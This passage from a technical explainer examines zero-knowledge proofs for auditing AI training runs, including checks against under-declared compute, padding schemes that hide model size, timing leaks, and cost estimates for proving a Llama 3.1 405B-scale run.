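The total, whether public or secret, counts the operations declared in the specification, which may be fewer than the GPUs perform. The protocol therefore includes checks against under-declaring. Suppose a trainer uses twice as much data as the committed dataset contains. About half the steps then use records outside it, so a check on a randomly chosen input fails about half the time. Seven checks catch the trainer with a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁷, or 99.2 per cent. If the trainer uses only 10 per cent more data than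 declared, the auditor needs 49 checks to reach 99 per cent. The checks work equally well with hidden positions.

### Trust in the network devices

The devices on the cables are the hardest part to repair because they read the messages themselves, which include gradients and, when machines exchange slices of the model, weights. In the main text, the auditor owns the devices or, in a weaker version, the trainer's network cards run signed software that does the same job. A device that secretly stored its input could give the auditor the entire model.

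The formal appendix deals with a smaller risk, that an auditor who knows what the traffic probably looks like could hash guesses and compare them with the published hashes. The devices therefore use a secret key that the auditor doesn't have. But the trainer's side holds the key, and a device that cooperated with the trainer could produce valid hashes for messages that never crossed the cable. The appendix assumes that this doesn't happen, and leaves open what to do about hacked devices, collusion and side channels.

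Baker and colleagues, who consider such devices for agreements between states, want both sides to vet the devices and tightly limit what they can do. They list designing suitable devices as an unsolved problem. Joint vetting would suit both parties better than letting either one control the hardware, but the auditor's confidence in the whole run would then depend on the vetting as well as the mathematics.

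### What the paper proves and leaves open

The formal appendix gives only proof sketches. They show that a trainer who passes the audit has very probably done the sampled work correctly. The paper describes this result as good enough to detect large-scale cheating, but doesn't claim that it is good enough to detect a single false step.

The privacy result is also limited to proofs made one after another in a single audit session. The paper explicitly makes no claim about proofs that run at the same time, so a developer facing several regulators at once would be outside the guarantee. More importantly, the result shows only that the proofs add nothing to the public record. The tensor shapes, step count and schedule are in that record or follow from it, so the statement that an outsider could infer only layers and approximate scale is an informal judgement, not a theorem.

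The appendix and the main text also describe the program differently. The main text uses one public program for every model, while in the appendix the trainer compiles a program from the specification and keeps it secret. A standard zkVM proof reveals an identifier for its program, so in the appendix's version the identifier would change with the architecture, and an auditor could test guesses against it. The single program is safer unless the trainer adds a layer of recursion that hides the identifier.

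The paper lists 13 open problems. Its authors think the riskiest is proving the backward pass of a transformer with at least a million weights, with results that match the GPUs bit for bit. Kaizen has proved backward passes for a larger network, but that network was an image classifier and the proofs used whole-number arithmetic. The authors say they would have to redesign the protocol if a bit-for-bit proof turned out to be impossible for GPU arithmetic.

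Mixture-of-experts models are another open problem, and they would add a new leak. When the experts sit on different machines, the choice of expert for each token decides which machine receives it. The number and size of the messages would then depend on the training text, and the network devices would record that pattern. The paper proposes adding a hash of these choices to the chain at every step. This would bind the trainer to the choices but would not hide the traffic from whoever controls the devices.

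## How does padding to a standard circuit work, and what does it hide?

Most of what an auditor learns beyond the claim itself comes from sizes, and a trainer can hide an exact size by padding it with dummy work. Suppose a regulator publishes a list of standard model sizes, each r times the one before. The trainer picks the smallest standard size that fits the model and fills the rest with dummy work. If the dummy work looks exactly like real work, the auditor learns only the model's size class.

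### The price of a size class

A model slightly larger than one standard size has to grow almost to the next, so in the worst case padding multiplies the proving work by r (assuming that work is proportional to size). To get the average, write the cost factor as rᵘ, where u is 0 for a model that fills its class and close to 1 for one that has only just entered it. If models are spread evenly on a log scale, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average factor is

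∫₀¹ rᵘ du = (r − 1) / ln r

If the largest size in a range is R times the smallest, the range contains about ln R / ln r classes. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) measures a padding rule's leakage as the number of bits needed to tell its classes apart, which is log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up. The table omits the rounding and covers models from 1 billion to 1 trillion weights, whose exact size would take up to 40 bits to write down.

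| Rule | Classes | Bits revealed | Worst cost factor | Average cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.1 | 73 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| r = 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.44 |
| r = 10 | 3 | 1.6 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Padmé | about 570 | 9.2 | 1.03 | 1.007 |

Padding multiplies a developer's total bill over many runs by a bit less than the average factor, because the largest runs in each class account for more of the bill and need the least padding. For r = 2, the total is 1.39 times as large as it would be without padding, and for r = 10 it is 2.6 times as large.

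Developers can also adjust a planned model's size until it fills its class, so that it needs almost no padding. This would barely affect performance, which changes little near the best split between model size and training text. But an auditor who expects this will guess that every model is near the top of its class, and the padding will then hide much less than the width of the class suggests.

A trainer could add a random amount of padding instead of padding to a size class, but this fails when an observer sees many proofs. Nikitin and colleagues exclude it partly because an adversary can usually cancel it out statistically. If a trainer adds a random amount of dummy work, between 0 and 100 per cent of the real work, to each of 100 audits of one model, the smallest of the 100 will on average be within 1 per cent of the real size.

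### Padmé

Padmé is the rule that Nikitin and colleagues designed for encrypted files, whose lengths can identify them even when their contents are secret. It allows only lengths that have few significant binary digits. For a file of L bytes, the rule is:

1. Let E be log₂ L, rounded down.
2. Let S be the number of binary digits needed to write E.
3. Round L up until its last E − S binary digits are all zero.

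For L = 9, or 1001 in binary, E is 3 and S is 2, so the last digit must be zero and the file grows to 10 bytes. This 11 per cent increase is the worst case. The maximum increase shrinks to roughly 1 / (2 log₂ L) as files grow, whereas padding to a power of two can nearly double even a large file.

In tests on real files, Padmé increased file size by 3 per cent on average. It cut the share of files that an observer could identify by size alone from 83 to 3 per cent among 56,000 Ubuntu packages, and from 87 to 3 per cent among 191,000 YouTube videos.

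These results depend on thousands of files sharing the classes. Llama 3.1 405B has 405.8 billion weights, for which E is 38 and S is 6, so Padmé would round the number up to a multiple of 2³², or 408.0 billion. An auditor would know that the model has between 403.7 and 408.0 billion weights. Padmé's overhead is low because this range is so narrow, which also means it hides very little about the model's scale. There are far fewer large models than YouTube videos, so most of the 570 classes would be empty and a typical model would be alone in its class.

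### Several dimensions at once

A model has several sizes, and padding them separately multiplies the costs. If the trainer pads the width by a factor of r, a full matrix grows by r² because it has more rows and more columns. Layers, sequence length and steps each add a factor of r. In general, if the work grows with the power e of some dimension, the worst factor is rᵉ and the average is (rᵉ − 1) / (e ln r). For r = 2:

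| Dimension | Worst cost factor | Average cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 4 | 2.16 |
| Layers | 2 | 1.44 |
| Sequence length | 2 | 1.44 |
| Steps | 2 | 1.44 |
| All four | 32 | 6.5 |

Where attention grids take up most of the proving time, as in the checkpoint proofs by Liang and colleagues, sequence length counts twice and the average rises to 9.7. The trainer could keep the worst case for all four dimensions down to 2 by making each class only 15 per cent larger than the one before.

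The auditor also learns more, because the bits revealed by each parameter's class add up. With five classes each for width, depth and sequence length and ten for the number of steps, there are 1,250 combinations, so the auditor learns 10.3 bits.

Hiding the shape in some other way and padding only the total takes less work. Take the earlier choice between 24 layers of width 2,048 and 48 layers of width 1,024, which have 1.21 and 0.60 billion weights in their layers. A circuit with room for either shape needs 48 layers of width 2,048, or 2.42 billion weights, which doubles the work for the larger model and quadruples it for the smaller. If the trainer commits to the shape, as in the systems by Cong and colleagues, the total only needs padding to 1.21 billion weights. The larger model then needs no padding, and the smaller one is padded to twice its size.

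Cong and colleagues state the complexity of zkSMART, their system based on sparse matrices, for M matrices that are all n × n. A plain transformer layer has four d × d matrices and two feed-forward matrices with sides d and 4d. Padding all six to 4d × 4d would multiply the work by eight. A trainer could probably avoid this by cutting every matrix into square tiles of one fixed size. With tiles of 1,024 × 1,024, the wider model has 1,152 tiles and the deeper one has 576, so the trainer only has to pad the number of tiles. Tiling makes the committed structure longer, because the proof has to add up the products of the tiles.

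zkVMs have the same problem with their tables. Miden finds the longest part of its execution trace, rounds its length up to a power of two and pads every other part to match. If three parts had 1,000,000, 300,000 and 50,000 rows, padding would raise the total from 1.35 million to 3.15 million. The increase can be larger in proofs about many separate computations. *Ragged multi-instance GKR for Poseidon2b*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, compares padding every computation to the size of the largest with handling each at its own size. With one table of 2²⁰ entries and seven of 2¹⁴, padding raises the total number of entries about sevenfold.

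When a proof machine uses recursion, it must also be able to prove that it checked a proof with any possible combination of table sizes. If 20 tables can each have ten sizes, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Hemo, Jue and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Jagged Polynomial Commitments* by packing all the tables into one long list. The circuit that checks the proof then depends only on the total number of entries, so the machine needs size classes for that total instead of for each of the 20 tables.

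### Universal circuits

The most general standard circuit is a universal circuit, which can imitate every circuit with up to n gates. Leslie Valiant gave the first compact constructions in 1976. The circuit contains n programmable gates and a network of switches between them. Each switch takes two values, a and b, and a secret control bit p. It computes t = p · (b − a) and outputs a + t and b − t. With a = 7 and b = 4, the outputs are 7 and 4 if p is 0, and 4 and 7 if p is 1. The trainer sets the control bits so that each gate's output reaches the gates that need it. The network is public, but the routes are part of the witness.

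The number of switches grows as n log n. Counting only multiplications, Valiant's two constructions have leading terms of 5n log₂ n and 4.75n log₂ n. In 2021, Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced the leading term to 3n log₂ n in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* by removing switches whose settings were always the same. They also proved a lower bound of 2.95n log₂ n for circuits built within their framework, so this approach can improve little further.

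These results are for circuits on single bits, but a switch for field elements also takes one multiplication, so the same count should apply to circuits on field elements. A model with 2³⁰ weights needs about 2³¹ additions and multiplications to process one token. At that size, each gate needs 3 × 31 = 93 switches.

*Breaking the Size Barrier* (Disser, Günther and colleagues) replaces two-input gates with programmable lookup tables, which makes universal circuits for common functions 1.13 to 2.18 times smaller. A variant that reveals how many inputs and outputs each table has, but still hides its contents and connections, is up to 1.45 times smaller again.

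In a proof system, random checks can replace the network of switches. *MIRAGE*, by Kosba, Papadopoulos and colleagues, uses a universal circuit that reads the hidden computation as a list of operations, each of which labels the values it uses. In the earlier example (x₁ + w)(x₂ + w), with w = 4, the label for w appears in both additions. The trainer also supplies the list sorted by label, and the circuit checks that neighbouring entries with the same label have the same value, which is 4 for w. It also checks that the sorted list is a reordering of the original, using the random test described earlier for expert scores. The trainer has to commit to the list before learning the random number, and the proof system allows this without putting the commitment inside the circuit.

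The work in this design grows in proportion to the number of operations, without the factor of log n. For a cap of N operations, the trainer needs about 90N curve multiplications, plus 25 for each public input. An ordinary Groth16 proof needs about five curve multiplications for each multiplication in the circuit, if every multiplication produces one new value. Universality therefore multiplies the work by at least about 18, and by more for circuits with many additions, which add almost no work in Groth16.

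An earlier universal system, described in *Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015), requires knowing only a limit on a program's running time. Kosba and colleagues estimate that it takes 5,000 curve multiplications per step of the program.

Each of these circuits has a public cap on the size of the computation, so the trainer still has to pad to a size class. As with any hidden circuit, the auditor also needs a proof that the computation is legitimate.

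### A template with hidden switches

A template is a public circuit for one family of models, such as transformers, with enough room for the largest model it should cover. Secret switches turn parts of it off. For a layer that computes F(x) and adds it to its input, the template computes

x′ = x + s · F(x)

where s is a secret number. A constraint s · s = s ensures that s is 0 or 1. With x = (3, 1) and F(x) = (0.5, −2), the layer outputs (3.5, −1) if the switch is on and (3, 1) if it is off.

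A trainer who only wants to prove a finished model's loss doesn't need this switch, because a dummy layer whose output matrix is all zeros has the same effect. During training, though, that matrix wouldn't stay zero. Its gradient is the product of the gradient arriving from above and the layer's own inputs, and neither is usually zero, so the dummy layer would begin to learn after one update. Multiplying by s also multiplies the gradients by s, so a layer with s = 0 gets no gradient and stays off.

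To hide the width, the template can multiply each layer's output by a secret list of ones followed by zeros, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) for a model of width 2 in a template of width 4. The added zeros affect normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values. The mean of (3, 1) is 2, but the mean of (3, 1, 0, 0) is 1. The template therefore has to divide by the secret width instead of its own, and keep the dummy positions at zero afterwards. Dummy tokens cause a similar problem in softmax. Two real tokens with scores of 0 each get half of the attention, but if two dummy tokens also have scores of 0, each of the four gets a quarter. According to Miden's documentation, the padding in its tables also has to contain whatever values satisfy the constraints.

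The template can also hide small design choices. To hide the activation function, it can combine the tables for ReLU and its alternatives into one table that labels each function, and the trainer keeps the chosen label secret. Multiplying the mean by a secret bit lets one circuit cover both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

The main advantage of a template over a universal circuit is that the auditor can read it. The loss formula and the update rule are outside the switches, so a trainer can't replace them with a formula that always outputs 2.1 or one that inserts stolen weights. The auditor learns that the model belongs to the family and fits within the template's maximum dimensions. A template with many dimensions requires a lot of extra computation for small models, though, because the overheads from padding each dimension multiply.

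### A menu of sizes

A regulator could limit this waste by publishing templates ranging from small to very large. Each trainer would use the smallest one that fits. If each template is twice as large as the previous one and the models have similar proportions, padding multiplies the work by 1.44 on average.

The trainer can also hide which template it used by adding a layer of recursion, as in Zexe, provided the checking circuit has a fixed shape. The trainer still does the proving work only for that template, so a small model's proof arrives sooner than a large one's, which can reveal the model's approximate size.

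| Standard circuit | Extra work | What the auditor learns | Can it exclude a fake loss formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| universal, with switches (Liu and colleagues) | 93 switches per gate at 2³¹ gates | a cap on the number of gates | only with a further proof |
| universal, with random checks (Kosba and colleagues) | at least about 18 times | a cap on the number of operations | only with a further proof |
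| one template | up to the product of the padding factors | the family and its maximum dimensions | yes |
| a menu of templates | 1.44 times on average, if each entry is twice the last | the entry, unless recursion hides it | yes |

### Cheap dummies and the clock

In many systems, dummy work takes less computation than real work, although the overhead factors given so far assume that the two are equal. *SRE* (Ku, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the proving time in systems based on elliptic curves goes into multi-scalar multiplication, the long sum of curve points that makes up a commitment. A zero contributes nothing to this sum, so *Twist and Shout* (Setty and Thaler) describes committing to a zero as taking no work, while each 1 takes a single addition of curve points. If a trainer doubles the size of a circuit by adding zeros, and only the other 30 per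 cent of the work doubles, proving takes 30 per cent longer instead of 100 per cent.

The trainer can skip zeros in the rest of the work too. In Setty and Thaler's sumchecks, the trainer's work depends mostly on the non-zero entries. *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, by Li, Liang and Dong, does the same for the matrix products of neural networks, making the trainer's time proportional to the number of non-zero weights.

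But zeros still add to the setup data in some schemes. A universal setup needs one public point for every entry, including the zeros, so at 48 bytes per point a table of 2⁴⁰ entries needs 53 TB. The square-root scheme that zkLLM uses needs only about a million points, or 50 MB, for the same table.

This saving undoes part of the hiding. In *ZK-Value* (2026), a system for proving how much training data is worth, the trainer keeps a list of the non-zero cells and skips the others in the sumcheck. The messages are identical to those from a trainer who skipped nothing, so they don't reveal how many cells were zero, but the time saved depends on the data. A model with 24 layers of width 1,024 in a template of width 2,048 uses a quarter of the template's 1.21 billion weights. At the speed that Liang and colleagues measured, committing to a full template would take about 161 seconds, while software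 that skips zeros would finish this model in about 40.

The timing leaks in Zcash and Penumbra show that such differences are measurable, though Zellic suggests that Penumbra's difference may be especially large because its circuit checks less for dummy payments. Other shortcuts besides skipping zeros also depend on secret numbers. Ku and colleagues speed up multi-scalar multiplication by about 30 per cent by finding bit patterns that several of the numbers share, and the saving could vary with how repetitive the secret numbers are.

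Hash-based commitments take work even for zeros, so designers of systems that use them leave the padding out. Succinct's zkVM joins the real rows of its tables into one long list and commits only to those. According to Succinct's *Main Trace Commitment*, the prover "reports the real height" of each table. The padded tables exist only in the equations that the auditor checks. This avoids the extra work of padding but puts the tables' real sizes into the proof, where they stay until recursion hides them.

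In a zkVM, a shortcut can also change the length of the trace. zkSecurity's *Non-unified Curve Addition May Leak Information about Addends* warns that a program may reveal which kind of curve addition it performed if different kinds take different numbers of cycles. A template program that skips switched-off layers would have the same flaw.

A trainer can close the timing leak by filling the unused space with random numbers instead of zeros and letting the switches discard the results. For layers, the switch should come only after F(x), so that real values pass through the dummy layer. If the template also multiplies the layer's input by s, nearly everything inside the dummy layer can be zero. Using random numbers brings back all the computation that padding adds. Mukherjee and colleagues note that code that branches on its data is often faster than constant-time code, which may tempt companies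 to use it.

Alternatively, the trainer can keep padding with zeros, which take little compute, and answer on a fixed schedule. Someone who sees only the messages learns only the size class, and the trainer does little more than the real computation. To hide the early finish from the data centre's owner as well, the trainer could give the machines other work, such as proofs for another audit. Dummy work that takes as much compute as real work is therefore necessary only against someone who can watch the hardware and tell one job from another.

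### Designs that don't fit the template

Templates lag behind research. Suppose a regulator had published a transformer template in which every attention head has its own keys and values, and a developer wanted to prove a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, in which 128 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. For a finished model, the developer could fill the template with 16 copies of each set, and the proof would be larger but valid. This doesn't work for training, because the template would update each copy with the gradient from its own head, and the copies would drift apart. The real run added up the gradients from all 16 heads and updated the shared set once.

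The regulator could add the new feature to the template, but everyone would then see it. If the change came soon after one developer's request, they could guess which developer had asked for it. Adding several features at once on fixed dates, including some nobody has asked for, would make guessing harder. This wouldn't protect a developer whose trade secret is a new attention mechanism, because the template has to spell out the mechanism.

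Such a developer could use a template with a blank space, where a small universal circuit or a committed structure computes the secret part. Disser and colleagues describe earlier work that did this for car insurance, hiding only the private parts of the insurer's pricing formula in universal circuits and leaving the rest public. In a language model, the template would have to stop the hidden part from copying the next token from its input. The public part would have to give it only the tokens before the one it predicts, which means either repeating the hidden part for each position or proving that its structure makes each prediction depend only on earlier tokens.

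## Is padding affordable for a frontier run?

Padding multiplies the cost of a proof, so whether a trainer can afford padding depends on the cost of the unpadded proof. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that cost could range from a few thousand dollars to more than $100 billion, depending on how much of the run the proof covers.

### What proving costs today

Most published proving times come from the researchers who built each system. Xia and colleagues reran several public systems on their own machines in 2026, which gives a check on some of those times. The table lists their measurements alongside other recent figures and an estimate for a much larger model.

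| Task | Time or speed | Hardware | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning step, 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | one A100 | measurement from the rerun |
| The same step, 13 billion weights | 327 seconds | one A100 | measurement from the rerun |
| Writing text with GPT-2, 0.12 billion weights | 174 tokens per minute | one CPU server | developers' measurement |
| Writing text with Gemma 3, 0.27 billion weights | 86 tokens per minute | one CPU server | developers' measurement |
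| Running Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | one H100 | company's early benchmark |
| Loss of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds | one A100 | sum of separate benchmarks |
| Sampled check of one training step, Llama 3.1 405B | 7 hours | 1,024 GPUs | estimate |

The first two rows cover low-rank fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues, who designed the system, put the slowdown at about a thousand times the ordinary step, whereas Xia and colleagues calculate up to 11,100 times. The higher figure is hard to believe because it implies that the ordinary step on 2,048 tokens took 23 milliseconds. Such a step needs about four operations per weight per token, or 5.7 × 10¹³ for the smaller model. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the step must take at least 0.18 seconds. The baseline probably covered only part of the model. Against a whole step, the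 slowdown is at most about 1,400 times, and a thousand is a reasonable round estimate.

The same measurements give a rough estimate of how much proving time padding would add. The larger model has nearly twice as many weights as the smaller one, but its proof took only 29 per cent longer. Padding the input adds more time. For the smaller model, a step on 512 tokens took 76 seconds to prove, and padding it to 2,048 tokens would more than triple that.

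GPU memory may limit padding before proving time does. On 2,048 tokens, the proof's memory use peaked at 39.9 GB for the smaller model and 56.2 GB for the larger one. Padding the smaller model to the size of the larger would add little more than a minute of proving time, but the proof would no longer fit on a 40 GB card.

Proofs of inference have become much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole generated answer at once, where earlier systems proved one token at a time. The table gives its speeds on a single server, and it reaches 1,855 tokens per minute across many machines. In one setting, Xia and colleagues got 89 per cent of the speed the developers reported, but could not get the software to prove a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration.

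The figure for Gemma 4 31B comes from Attestable, a start-up that announced its prover in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company's technical post gives an input limit of 16,000 tokens, says that the prover rounds the numbers in matrix products to 8-bit integers, and labels the benchmarks "alpha results". Attestable has not named its proof system or said how much memory it needs.

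At 53 tokens per second, an H100 proves about 3.3 × 10¹² model operations per second. In the Llama run, each H100 did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful training operations per second, so proving at Attestable's speed is about 120 times slower than computing. That ratio may not hold for training, which needs finer rounding than inference.

### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computation required by 500,000, a figure they calculated for inference. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as the overhead of proving training, and describe their own design as needing roughly five orders of magnitude less computation. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of a 13-billion-weight model on an A100, while the same GPU can generate 668 tokens per second without a proof. Counting the 803 seconds as the time to prove one token gives a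 factor of 803 × 668, or about 536,000.

The 803 seconds covered a prompt of 2,048 tokens, and spreading the time over all of them lowers the slowdown factor to about 260. That is too low, because a GPU generates text much less efficiently than it reads a prompt or trains. At its peak speed, an A100 could read the 2,048 tokens in 0.17 seconds, which would make the proof about 4,700 times slower. The original figure is reasonable if every generated token needs a new proof, but it overstates the slowdown from proving training by a factor of a hundred or more.

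### Proving every step

At a thousand times the cost of training, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost $100 billion. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would need about 180 years to do it. Even if someone could prove training as fast as Attestable proves inference, it would still cost about $12 billion. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, but no plausible error would bring the cost near the training budget. Padding to size classes, each twice the size of the one before, would increase the work by 44% on average, adding between $5 billion and $44 billion.

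Proving the GPUs' exact arithmetic, including rounding, would cost far more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a circuit needs about 90 constraints to check one multiplication and the addition that follows it. They assume that a GPU proves a million constraints per second and costs $2 an hour. Training uses each weight of Llama 3.1 405B three times per token, so a full check of 2,048 tokens needs

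2,048 × 401.6 billion × 3 × 90 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints.

At their prices, this comes to about $120 million. Checking all the arithmetic for 2,048 tokens would cost more than the entire run, which processed 15.6 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a total of 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints for this case, which is 25 times higher and doesn't follow from the dimensions they list, but the method is unaffordable with either count.

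Small fine-tuning jobs cost much less to prove and pad than a frontier run. At the measured speed, proving 1,000 low-rank steps on a 7-billion-weight model would take about 70 GPU-hours, or $140 at $2 an hour. Padding would add $62 on average. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could afford to prove every step and hide the size of the job.

### Proving the finished model's loss

A checkpoint proof costs the same however long the training took. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model, which comes to about 7 cents at $2 an hour. Padding that doubles the work would add another 7 cents.

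Nobody has published a proving time for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but two extrapolations give a range. Proving one 512-token sequence would take about 10 minutes if the time keeps growing as slowly as it does between 0.125 and 13 billion weights, or 68 minutes if it grows in proportion to the number of weights. The trainer would also have to commit to the weights once, which at the measured rate would take 14 to 16 hours on one GPU and cost about $30.

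One sequence is little evidence of a model's quality, so the auditor might ask for 1,000, which would cost between $350 and $2,300. Suppose the trainer also pads the width, number of layers and sequence length to size classes that double at each step, and the model falls at the bottom of its class in all three. The work then grows by a factor of up to 4 × 2 × 4 = 32, and the cost rises to at most $73,000, or 0.07 per cent of a $100 million budget.

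The 131 seconds may be too optimistic, because some of the benchmarks behind it are estimates from measurements at other sizes. Liang and colleagues also reuse code from zkLLM, which ran more slowly when Xia and colleagues tested it than its developers had reported. A 7-billion-weight model took about 25 minutes in that test, against 13 minutes for a 13-billion-weight model in the original paper, though the test used a modified version of the software and a slower type of A100. Even if the true time were ten times the published time, the worst case would stay below 1 per cent of the budget.

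Memory is a bigger obstacle than money. The largest matrix in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 × 53,248 entries, and padding its dimensions to powers of two raises the total to 2³⁰. If the software holds every entry as a 32-byte field element, the padded matrix takes 34 GB and fits on one GPU. Doubling both dimensions raises this to 137 GB, more than an A100 can hold, so the trainer would have to split the matrix into tiles.

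### Proving sampled steps

A regulator who wants to check the training itself, and not just the finished model, can ask for sampled proofs, as in the zkVM design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They estimate the cost for a run of 100,000 steps on a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the auditor picks | Cost of one proof | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one operation, such as a matrix product | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
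| the forward or backward pass of one layer | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| the forward or backward pass of six layers in a row | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| all 126 layers, forward and backward | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million budget. Doubling all the work would therefore add another 0.33 per cent.

These are all estimates, since nobody has built the prover. The proofs are cheap because the program checks only 4,605 entries of each matrix product. Take the matrix that computes the queries in an attention layer, which is 16,384 × 16,384. Each entry of its output is a sum of 16,384 products, and so is each entry of the gradient for its input. Each entry of the gradient for the weights is a sum of 2,048 products, one per token. Checking 4,605 entries of all three takes

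4,605 × (16,384 + 16,384 + 2,048) × 90 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ constraints.

Each of the three feed-forward matrices takes about twice as many constraints. With the attention scores and activation functions, a layer comes to 2.1 × 10¹¹ constraints, and 126 layers come to 2.6 × 10¹³. Proving them takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs.

Most steps in the Llama run processed about 16.8 million tokens, roughly 8,000 times the 2,048 covered by the $14,000 proof. Checking a gradient entry across the whole batch would mean adding up 16.8 million products instead of 2,048, and by the same formula a full proof would cost about $3.4 million. The auditor can avoid this cost by choosing one machine at random and checking only its share of the gradient, then checking separately that the shares add up.

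Padding also adds less proving work with sampling than it does in other systems. The work grows with the length of the sums, not the number of weights, so doubling a model's width quadruples its weights but only about doubles the work. Padding just the feed-forward width of Llama 3.1 405B from 53,248 to 65,536 would add about 10 per cent to a full-step proof. The dummy entries exist only in the proof, so they add no work for the GPUs that trained the model.

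Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 90 constraints per multiply-add, with a range of 50 to 150. The next table, calculated from their figures, shows how the cost changes across that range and with the choice of size classes. The added costs are averages and assume that work grows in proportion to class size, so they are somewhat high for padding the width.

| | 50 constraints | 90 constraints | 150 constraints |
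|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs without padding | $181,000 | $326,000 | $543,000 |
| Added by classes 1.1 times apart | $9,000 | $16,000 | $27,000 |
| Added by classes 2 times apart | $80,000 | $144,000 | $241,000 |
| Added by classes 10 times apart | $527,000 | $948,000 | $1.58 million |

The choice of size classes affects the cost of padding more than the uncertainty about constraints does. Spacing classes 10 times apart instead of 2 multiplies the average added cost by more than six, while needing 150 constraints instead of 50 only triples it. Padding adds the most, $4.9 million, when a model has just entered a tenfold class and needs 150 constraints. That is 4.9 per cent of the budget, which a trainer would notice but could still pay.

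The assumed speed of a million constraints per second could matter more than either, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that it may be optimistic for this kind of circuit. At a tenth of the speed, every figure in the table would be ten times as high, and doubling the work at 90 constraints would add $3.3 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also think a redesigned circuit might need only 30 to 50 constraints, and that a shortcut that tolerates rounding errors could cut the main cost by a factor of 10 to 100, but both are open research problems.

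The number of proofs needed also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think $15,000 to $25,000 of proofs would be enough to check just that a run stayed under a compute limit, so doubling them would add very little cost. Detecting subtler cheating takes far more proofs. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, ten full-step proofs would miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time, and the cheaper checks in the mix each cover only a small part of a step. With 500 full-step proofs, the chance of missing them all falls below 1 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 such proofs would cost $7 million to $14 million, and doubling that would be a substantial expense.

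For the $326,000 mix, padding costs little compared with the rest of the scheme. The trainer has to make the GPUs repeat their results bit for bit, which slows training. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. Most of the Llama run used 8,192 tokens, so if the same percentage holds at that scale, repeatability would cost $8.2 million, about 25 times as much as doubling the proofs. This is the only part of their cost estimate based on a measurement of training itself, and it doesn't include the extra slowdown they expect when the GPUs in one server split each layer between them.

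Their dollar figures also cover only dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the program would have to check every active expert behind a sampled entry, or eight per token in Kimi K2. Each expert is small, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't estimate the total cost because they haven't yet decided how to sample such models.

### When the auditor can see the cluster

All of this assumes that the auditor sees only proofs and commitments. An auditor who also sees the training cluster can estimate the scale of a run from evidence that padding a proof doesn't touch:

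- **Chip-hours and power use.** These show the total amount of computation. The trainer can hide it only by keeping the machines busy for longer.
- **Network traffic.** Hiding the true volume takes dummy messages, which are cheap if the network has spare capacity and slow the training if it doesn't.
- **Hashes that the GPUs publish during training.** If the trainer hashes every layer separately, hashing dummy layers as well would roughly double an overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. One hash per step avoids this, but its timing still shows the pace of the run.

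If an observer can read the power meters, the trainer has to do dummy work on the training cluster, so the cost of padding scales with the whole training budget instead of the proving bill. For a $100 million run, padding to classes 2 times apart would add $44 million on average and up to $100 million in the worst case. Classes 10 times apart would add $290 million on average, nearly three times the cost of the run. Padding the sampled proofs to classes 2 times apart would add only $144,000 on average, about 300 times less than padding the run to the same classes. With the same number of GPUs, the average padding for classes 2 times apart would also stretch a 67-day run to 97 days, and a competitor could release a better model in the extra 30 days.

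Smaller classes cost less but may hide nothing. Classes 1.1 times apart would add only $5 million on average, but an estimate of the Llama run from its GPUs and duration already ranges from 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so shifting the total by 10 per cent would make little difference. To make the estimate noticeably worse, the trainer needs classes at least about 2 times apart.

The trainer could fill the time with useful work instead, such as small experiments or answering customers' queries. If the company would have rented GPUs for those jobs anyway, the filler costs almost nothing. But an auditor can't tell useful filler from secret training. One goal Baker and colleagues set for verification is to account for all the computing in known AI data centres, for example by comparing the declared work with power meter readings. Unexplained filler would defeat this check. At an average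 padding factor of 1.44, the filler in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would come to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

So the auditor would have to check the filler too. The trainer could list dummy layers in the committed specification with their switches off, and the sampled proofs would cover them like any other layers. If the filler is other jobs, the trainer would have to prove separately that each job was what the trainer declared, and nobody has estimated the compute needed to prove a mixture of experiments and customer queries.

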